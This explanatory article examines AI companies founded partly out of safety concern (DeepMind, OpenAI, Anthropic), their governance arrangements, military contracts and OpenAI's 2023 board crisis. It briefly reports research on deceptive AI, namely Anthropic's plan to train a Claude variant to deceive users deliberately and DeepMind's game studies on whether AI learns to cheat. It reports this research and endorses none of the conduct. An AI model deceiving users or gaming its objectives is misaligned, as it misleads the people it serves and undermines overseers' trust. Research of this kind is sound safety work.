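# Safety-motivated organisations that build frontier AI to gain influence

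## Why people worried about AI decided to build it

Several of the companies that make the most capable artificial intelligence were started by people who thought such systems could do enormous harm, possibly including human extinction. They decided to build the technology anyway because they reasoned that whoever builds it has a say in how it turns out. Such companies are safety-motivated developers, meaning organisations that build frontier systems (AI models at or near the highest general capability at the time) and give reducing the dangers of AI as a founding reason for doing so. This strategy is older than AI. Socialist and green parties have joined governments whose policies they disliked, and some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb tried to use their position to influence what the American government did with it.

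Three AI developers fit the description. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and was an early advocate of work on AI safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and their announcement described both the possible benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do if built or used carelessly. A group of OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic in 2021. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they left because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely.

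### What a place at the frontier costs

Very few organisations can afford this work. The main cost is compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the processing those chips do. *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. A single data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $38 billion up front.

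The final training run for a released model accounts for a small part of what a company spends on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. At two much smaller Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of research compute. A company at the frontier therefore pays for many experiments that lead nowhere. A follower may be able to skip some of them by watching what works for the leaders, though Denain and Wu warn that three companies are too few to show whether followers do.

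Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that five laboratories made up the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Three of them have founders who cited safety as a reason for starting. The strategy has therefore worked as a way of getting close to the technology, but it is much harder to tell what that closeness has achieved.

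### The argument for building

Anthropic published a long statement of its reasoning, *Core views on AI safety*, in March 2023. The case for the strategy, set out as premises and a conclusion, is roughly as follows.

1. Very capable AI is probably coming soon, and the abstention of one careful group will not stop it.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems behave well.
3. Some of the dangers, and some of the remedies, appear only in large models, so safety researchers need such models to work on.
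4. Rivals, governments and the public listen to the organisations at the frontier more than they listen to outsiders.
5. Therefore people who take the dangers seriously should build frontier systems themselves.

Anthropic argued openly for the claims about ignorance and large models, but mostly took for granted the claims about inevitability and being heard.

Anthropic's argument for inevitability relied on a forecast. In 2019 several of its future founders, then at OpenAI, had worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as it gets larger and is trained on more data. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year. Some of the expected obstacles, such as logical reasoning, had already fallen, and Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. This evidence supports the view that progress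 will continue. But the strategy depends on a stronger claim, that progress would continue at much the same speed if people worried about safety stayed out, and a forecast for the whole field cannot establish that. The forecasters had also contributed to the progress they were predicting. According to the essay, the team that found the scaling laws went on to lead the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, partly because of those findings.

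The claim that safety research needs large models is better supported. Anthropic argued that the gravest problems may arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, among them debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. It also argued that if large models are dangerous, only work on large models will supply convincing proof. Renting access to a rival's model is not enough, since a researcher who wants to examine a model's inner workings or retrain it needs the model itself. These are sound reasons for working on large models, but weaker reasons for working on the very largest. Anthropic's essay answers that too much caution would leave safety research far behind the frontier, but it does not specify how far behind is too far.

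Anthropic uses three scenarios to explain why it might need to be heard. If safety turns out to be easy, the company's choices matter little. If it is hard but possible, the company's task is to find safe ways of training powerful systems and to spread them. If it is impossible, the company must gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI. This last role depends on institutions believing a company that is selling the product at the time. They might, because a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money. The role also depends on the company recognising when to sound the alarm, and Anthropic conceded that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

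In the online discussion that followed, an Anthropic employee declined to give official odds but said that opinion inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread across the scenarios. That puts the impossible case at about one in three, a chance the employee called terrifying. One reader objected that training ever larger models is fine in an easy world but very risky in a hard one, and wanted the company to stop scaling until it had worked out how GPT-4's abilities emerged from GPT-3's. Anthropic had admitted this tension in the essay, calling its position a balancing act, and the objection fairly describes what happens if the company gets the balance wrong.

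### Five claimed channels of influence

Influence works through at least five mechanisms, though supporters of the strategy speak of it as one thing. A developer can succeed at one mechanism while failing at another, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

*Core Views* gives most weight to research with frontier models. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a typical project, in which Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger planned to make a version of the company's model Claude that would deliberately deceive its users, to test whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Good evidence for this channel would be a finding that required a frontier model, that researchers elsewhere were not about to make, and that developers then used to make a system safer. Neither the number of papers nor the amount of effort shows this,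 though the amount of effort gives some sense of priorities. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, reported Anthropic's own figure that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026.

A developer can also set practices that rivals copy. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which customers, staff or governments reward one company for adopting a safety practice and competitors follow so as not to lose out. The leading candidate for such a practice is the scaling policy, a developer's published rules on which safeguards are due as its models become more capable. From 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards were not ready. Showing that rivals copied such a policy takes more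 than showing that theirs came later, because a common cause, such as pressure from governments, could have moved everyone. The copied policy also has to bind the rival, which can borrow the name and format and leave out whatever would cost money.

Governments consult the companies that build the technology, which gives a safety-motivated developer a voice in policy. SD Times' *Anthropic proposes transparency framework for frontier AI development* describes one attempt to use that voice, from July 2025. Anthropic wanted the law to require the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to forbid them to lie about their compliance. It suggested exempting smaller firms, such as those with revenue of $100 million or less, and argued against rigid government standards because tests of AI models go out of date within months. Evidence of influence would be a legal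 provision that followed a proposal like this one and that legislators would not have passed on the advice of academics and campaigners alone. A company's support for a rule that would lose it sales would also be much stronger evidence of its commitment to safety than support for rules it already obeys.

A company that is ahead can, in principle, use its lead to be more cautious. Amodei made a similar point on the day of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quoted his comparison with a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90 while working out how to do it safely. Proof would be a delay or a cancelled release that the company chose while it was ahead, at a cost that outsiders can estimate, and that it used for safety work. Anthropic's prospectus gives reasons for doubt. Wang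 and Soni found that it describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the same document, concluded that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, which would mean that a lead does little to make it more cautious.

The remaining channel is displacement, in which a careful developer takes the place of a careless one. This works only if the careful company's gain is another developer's loss, and the evidence on that is mixed. Computing capacity looks scarce. ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that customer demand exceeds its compute, and reports that it secured $5 billion of capacity in expensive short-term deals, which other developers could presumably have bid for. Capital looks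 less scarce, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If investors will fund every serious entrant, a careful one mostly adds to the number of developers instead of replacing a careless one.

### Objections

Joining the race may speed it up, because every capable newcomer adds to race dynamics, the pressure on developers to move faster or spend less on safety for fear that rivals will get ahead. In the 2023 discussion of the essay, one reader complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that professed the most concern about safety, were accelerating AI by competing with each other.

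Dependence on money may change an organisation's aims. The largest laboratories plan to spend far more than they earn, so their leaders have to keep investors and customers content. Critics expect this to lead to mission drift, in which the aims of surviving and growing gradually replace the founding aims. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases for computing and infrastructure, ANI reported.

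Seeking power provokes resistance. Reuters' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* notes the paradox that the company needs more power to make AI safer. Governments and rivals have no particular reason to accept a company gaining power for that purpose. OpenAI was founded partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic was founded out of distrust of OpenAI.

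The founders foresaw the danger of financial pressure and tried to guard against it through their companies' legal structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Part of its board is elected by a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. DeepMind and OpenAI made their own arrangements, which came under strain earlier.

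### The counterfactual problem

Claims for and against the strategy both depend on what would have happened if the organisation had not taken part, which nobody can observe. The organisation's influence is the difference between that and what did happen. A safety method hardly counts as influence if a rival would have published it a month later, and the same is true of a dangerous capability that a rival was about to release.

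The Anthropic employee in the 2023 discussion spoke of work that might raise the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%. Suppose it does. The company has added ten percentage points only if the chance would also have been 20% without the company. If its entry had already sped up the race and lowered the chance from 28% to 20%, the net gain is two points. If its entry had lowered the chance from 35%, the company has caused a net loss of five points despite its useful work. The 28% and 35% are invented, and nobody has real numbers for them.

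Without Anthropic, events could have gone several ways. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution there, gone to universities, or advised governments, and their investors would have put their money elsewhere. Anthropic's effect is also hard to judge because rivals respond to each other. Readers in 2023 disagreed about whether Anthropic had eased the race by holding back Claude in 2022 or worsened it when, as one of them believed, word of the model reached OpenAI. By 2021, it may well have been true that others would build advanced AI whatever Anthropic's founders did, but this was partly because people with similar worries had started DeepMind and OpenAI. That weakens the defence that someone else would have built it anyway, since those companies were following the same strategy.

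Evidence can still narrow the range. Letters and memos from the time show what people expected before they knew the outcome. Companies that were not founded for safety, such as Meta, give a rough idea of how a developer behaves without safety-motivated founders. Testimony needs more care, because the people who know most are often founders and employees who own shares in the company and have spent years acting on the belief that joining was right. Decisions that lost the organisation money or standing are the most informative, because an ordinary company in its position would probably have decided otherwise.

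## DeepMind's safety terms under Google's ownership

DeepMind was the earliest of the safety-motivated developers, and Google bought it within four years of its founding. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, calls safety a founding condition of the company. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation, reports that the investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind first raised. Thiel, however, had said his biggest fear was that the AI revolution would take too long to arrive.

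### The sale and its conditions

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014. According to Hodson, Hassabis did not have to sell, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. But Google had far more money and computing power than a games business was likely to provide. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind use both without giving up control.

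Two of those terms concerned safety. Within days of the sale, The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google would set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Hodson later learned from a person familiar with the transaction that the board was backed by a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior London barristers drafted the agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reports the other term, Google's pledge never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes.

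The terms were unusual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian that he could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to make the buyer use its inventions ethically and safely.

### What became of the ethics board

DeepMind would not say who sat on the board. Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a body concerned with long-term questions should do its work well rather than quickly. According to a timeline later published by Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the board held one informal meeting in 2015, and the company then effectively abandoned it. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reproduces the timeline.

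Hodson's sources gave a more favourable picture in 2019. One said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said all three founders sat on the board. Both accounts may be true. The agreement covered AGI, which did not exist, so the board could hold a legal right for years and have nothing to decide. Hodson also doesn't say who would determine that AGI had arrived.

A dispute over DeepMind's health care work gave an early sign of how well outside oversight would work. In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health to build a program to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work needed patients' records, so he appointed an Independent Review Panel. One of its members, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was just for show. Hodson reports that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind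 said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's head argued that the panel was more radical than Bracken had expected because its members were free to speak in public.

In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. Two years earlier, Suleyman had promised that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind said the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals agreed. The panel could only complain, so the real protection was the hospitals' ability to refuse, which they had because Google did not own the hospitals and they had signed contracts.

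### The attempt at a separate structure

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to get more autonomy from Google. One of their ideas, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), was to adopt a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. In April 2021, seven years after the sale, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, although the founders had wanted a board that would act as a check on Google.

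The founders had little to bargain with. Hodson reports that in 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million, spent £200 million on staff, and billed other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, for only £54 million. Its strengths were its researchers' loyalty to Hassabis and the good publicity from successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. These gave Google a reason to keep DeepMind happy, but not to sign away control of a technology it had bought and was still funding.

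Hassabis has defended the outcome. In remarks that Kirsch quotes, he describes redirecting the energy from a "trustless negotiation" into creating real trust, and says that "safety isn't about governance structures." He has a point, since a board that meets once protects nobody, and a founder whom Google's leaders trust may achieve more than one who is always consulting lawyers. But such trust depends on particular people staying in their posts and continuing to agree.

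### ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis warned Perrigo against "moving fast and breaking things" in AI. The week ChatGPT became a sensation, he told his biographer, "This is war," according to TBPN Digest, and complained that OpenAI had parked its tanks in his front yard. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its response. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind.

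The merger gave him more power inside Google than he had ever had, including charge of Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. It also ended DeepMind as a separate organisation. That probably made the 2014 conditions hard to apply, even for someone who wanted to, because they covered DeepMind's technology, which could no longer be told apart from Google's. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* describes Gemini as the work of a unified team that included DeepMind's staff.

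Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. He became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and "help influence what is to come". Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu assured staff that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but his main priority was the plan for Gemini. Hassabis may still influence Pichai, but he no longer makes the daily decisions about what to build and when to release it.

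### The end of the weapons pledge

For some years, Google's staff did more than the sale contract to keep the company out of military work. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and that Google abandoned the project. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance technologies. Hassabis and DeepMind also signed a public pledge that year not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

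Google removed the exclusions from its principles in February 2025. The blog post explaining the decision, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited global competition for leadership in AI. Two months later, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to have a chance of building AGI, and he said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win, so AI companies needed to work with governments. He added that freely available models had become nearly as good as the best private ones, so anyone could already use the technology for anything. He said Google's custom work would go to areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that the test had always been whether benefits substantially outweigh risks.

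That defence is accurate only if the principles consist of the general test. The specific prohibition is gone, and a prohibition is useful because it still applies when the people in charge become convinced that the benefits are large. The argument from freely available models is better, since refusing achieves little if the customer can get something similar elsewhere, but it is weaker for the most capable systems, which only a few companies can supply.

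Google went further in April 2026, when it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", which covers much more than cyber defence and biosecurity. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same terms earlier in the year, and Anthropic had refused them. Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who observed that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. A Google spokesperson called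 the contract an extension of an existing agreement and said the company still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

By the day Google signed, more than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, had asked Pichai to reject all classified work. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had spent two months trying to stop the deal from inside. In Turner (2026), *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recalls writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner says nobody acted on it before Google signed. This is Turner's side of the story, and he concedes that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that if Pichai overruled Hassabis,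 the strategy of steering Google from within was failing, and that if Hassabis agreed with the contract, he had moved a long way from the terms he negotiated in 2014.

### Why the conditions did not hold

A condition of sale binds the buyer only if someone can go to court, or withhold something the buyer needs, when the buyer breaks it. After the sale, DeepMind was the party most likely to object, but it could hardly sue Google, its only shareholder. The founders might have had a claim, but they worked for Google, and much of their payment depended on staying for several years. By 2025 Hassabis supported the change. The people the conditions were meant to protect, which in the case of AGI means everyone, had not signed the contract and could not read it.

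Terms like these need an enforcer whom the owner cannot dismiss or overrule. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to create an independent board with this role when it sold itself to Unilever in 2000. The enforcer also has to find out about breaches. Google employees argued in their letter that classified work makes this impossible, because even the company's own representatives cannot know how the military uses the models.

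Staff can informally enforce safety terms by threatening to leave. This worked in 2018 but failed in 2026, probably in part because rivals had by then taken the same contract. DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise to strengthen their position, and Engadget reports that they want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. In November 2026 their two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to clear the way for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. About 1,000 staff would qualify for membership, and the law would require Google to respect the result. Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. Recognition would force Google to deal with the unions but would not by itself create an ethics body.

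Resignations have continued. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids and left in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Some company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the reason Gemini 3.5 Pro, a planned flagship model, was running months late.

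### What DeepMind kept and gained

DeepMind has done safety research under Google for many years. *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games* (Meyer, 2017) describes an early project that used games to find out whether AI systems can learn to cheat. The work was useful, but simple games do not require a frontier model, and a university group could have done much the same. In 2024, a year after Anthropic published its scaling policy, Google DeepMind published its own, the Frontier Safety Framework. In 2026 it added a three-page statement on biological risks, with plans to prevent misuse of its models and to help detect and respond to outbreaks. Google wrote these commitments itself and can change them, as it did with its AI principles.

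Hassabis's standing has grown more clearly. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. In 2026 he proposed a standards body within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger required one. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the idea, but said everyone at the frontier already agreed on the need for outside testing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the tests found a model dangerous. The proposal got attention because Hassabis made it, but his influence on policy remains modest unless a government acts on it.

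### If DeepMind had not sold

An independent DeepMind would have needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and would probably have found a different large investor or fallen behind. Google had its own research group, Google Brain, and would almost certainly have built frontier systems without DeepMind, though perhaps later and with fewer people who worried about safety. Google would probably have sold them to the Pentagon too. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the Pentagon named eight companies when it announced classified-network agreements on 1 May. Most of them had never made a promise like Google's in 2014. The conditions of the sale therefore made little difference to Google's eventual position on military work. The sale itself had a larger effect on the rest of the industry, since it helped prompt the founding of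 OpenAI.

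## OpenAI's change from nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

After Google bought DeepMind, OpenAI's founders wanted a rival that no company owned. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI began that December as a nonprofit, so it could work for humanity's benefit without needing to earn a return for shareholders.

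The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but the nonprofit collected only about $130 million in donations over the following years. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A serious rival to Google needed computers on Google's scale, and by 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could pay for them. Musk wanted to control the company, but the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

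### The charter's promise to step aside

Two months later, OpenAI published a charter saying that its main duty was to humanity and that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

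No other leading developer had promised to step aside in this way, and the promise directly addressed the worry that a new laboratory would speed up the race. But OpenAI would itself judge which projects counted as safety-conscious and how close they were to AGI. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Staff had to act on that commitment every day, while the promise to step aside might never apply.

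OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that the company issued new principles in April 2026 that left it out. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. This is a different theory of safety from the charter's, which assumed that one project would reach AGI first and that the others should help it do so carefully. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had two statements of principle that conflicted on what to do when AGI is close.

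### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote in *Our structure* that it did this to scale up research and deployment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap it might be tempted to chase unlimited value and release something catastrophically dangerous. However, a cap that high removes the temptation only after enormous success, because an investor who put in $10 million would still profit from growth until the stake was worth $1 billion.

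Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, much of it as computing on its own cloud. In return it got a licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

### Five days in November 2023

By then the board had six members. Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without consulting any investor, and OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to treat their money as something like a donation. The directors owed their legal duty to the nonprofit's mission. They could even let the business collapse if they believed this served the mission, as Toner told executives during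 the crisis.

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in San Francisco, the four other directors dismissed Altman over a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before everyone else. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that night.

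Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale was now in doubt, and many employees stood to lose a lot of money. Sutskever later testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. The merger didn't happen, but this was probably the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a safety-conscious rival, as its charter had promised.

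On Sunday Altman went back to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Shortly before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

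The two sides reached a deal at about 10 p.m. on Tuesday, roughly four and a half days after the video call. Altman came back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair. In return, Altman agreed to stay off the board for the time being and to accept an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale reported in March 2024 that the dismissal had come from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

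Despite WilmerHale's finding, the affair still bears on safety, because a board cannot supervise what it does not know about. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. But the directors made their case badly. Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, but the staff never saw it. They had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors who would not explain themselves.

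### Whether the owner of the computers decides

Some critics argue that a developer that depends on other people's computing power has to behave like any profit-seeking firm, and that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI therefore could not survive an attempt to use it. In their view, investors and cloud companies will not spend billions on a laboratory that might refuse to release a model for altruistic reasons. If the laboratory resists, they say, the supplier can give its chips to another developer, and the researchers will move there too.

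The events of November 2023 support much of this. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's existing technology and the machines to run it, so if it had hired the staff, it could have carried on almost without interruption. It did not have to threaten to switch anything off. But its job offer worked because nearly everyone was prepared to take it, for reasons that included loyalty to Altman, the share sale and the board's silence. If half of them had been willing to stay, the directors would still have had a working laboratory, although they would have needed Microsoft or another supplier to keep it running.

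Later events also count against the strong form of the critics' claim. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan because two state officials objected, even though some of its funding depended on a change of structure. In 2026 it paused training and shelved a planned model over safety concerns. Investors and suppliers seem to tolerate delays that the company can survive, but they also seem able to block a decision that would destroy most of what they have paid for. This leaves OpenAI some room for caution, but it prevents the nonprofit's board from stopping the company in an emergency against the wishes of nearly everyone with money in it, which is what the board was there to do.

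If the directors had held out, most of OpenAI's researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft and continued their work there without a nonprofit overseeing them. The settlement at least kept the nonprofit formally in control, which later gave the state officials that control to defend.

### The superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips, falling to 2% if the company's computing power grew tenfold.

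The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come near its 20% allocation of computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his group had been struggling for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic two weeks later.

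The team produced research, including a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. But the promise had no schedule, and nobody outside the company could check it. When OpenAI's product teams wanted the same chips, the safety researchers could appeal only to the managers who had turned them down.

### The restructuring of 2025

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure back to Altman's removal and return. Investors had learned that a board they did not elect could dismiss the chief executive over a weekend, and they wanted a more ordinary company. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A later $40 billion round, led by Japan's SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the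 end of 2025.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit with shares and charitable work. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a coalition that campaigned against the conversion, notes that this plan would have left the nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could both object because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general had already opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025 nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and in May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI's lawyers complained in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious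 misconceptions", but by then the petitioners had got much of what they wanted. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from the two attorneys general. The department has an interest in claiming credit, but the order of events is consistent with its account.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The restructuring removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit would have received everything above that cap, and it gave up this claim in exchange for its stake. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The stake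 and the warrant give the Foundation, which is supposed to restrain the company, a strong financial interest in the company's growth.

The Foundation kept more power than its 26% suggests, and most of that power is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
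- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company cannot change its mission or sell itself without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents.

The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such changes, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes. The attorney general is an outside enforcer whom OpenAI cannot dismiss, and DeepMind's terms provided no such enforcer. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

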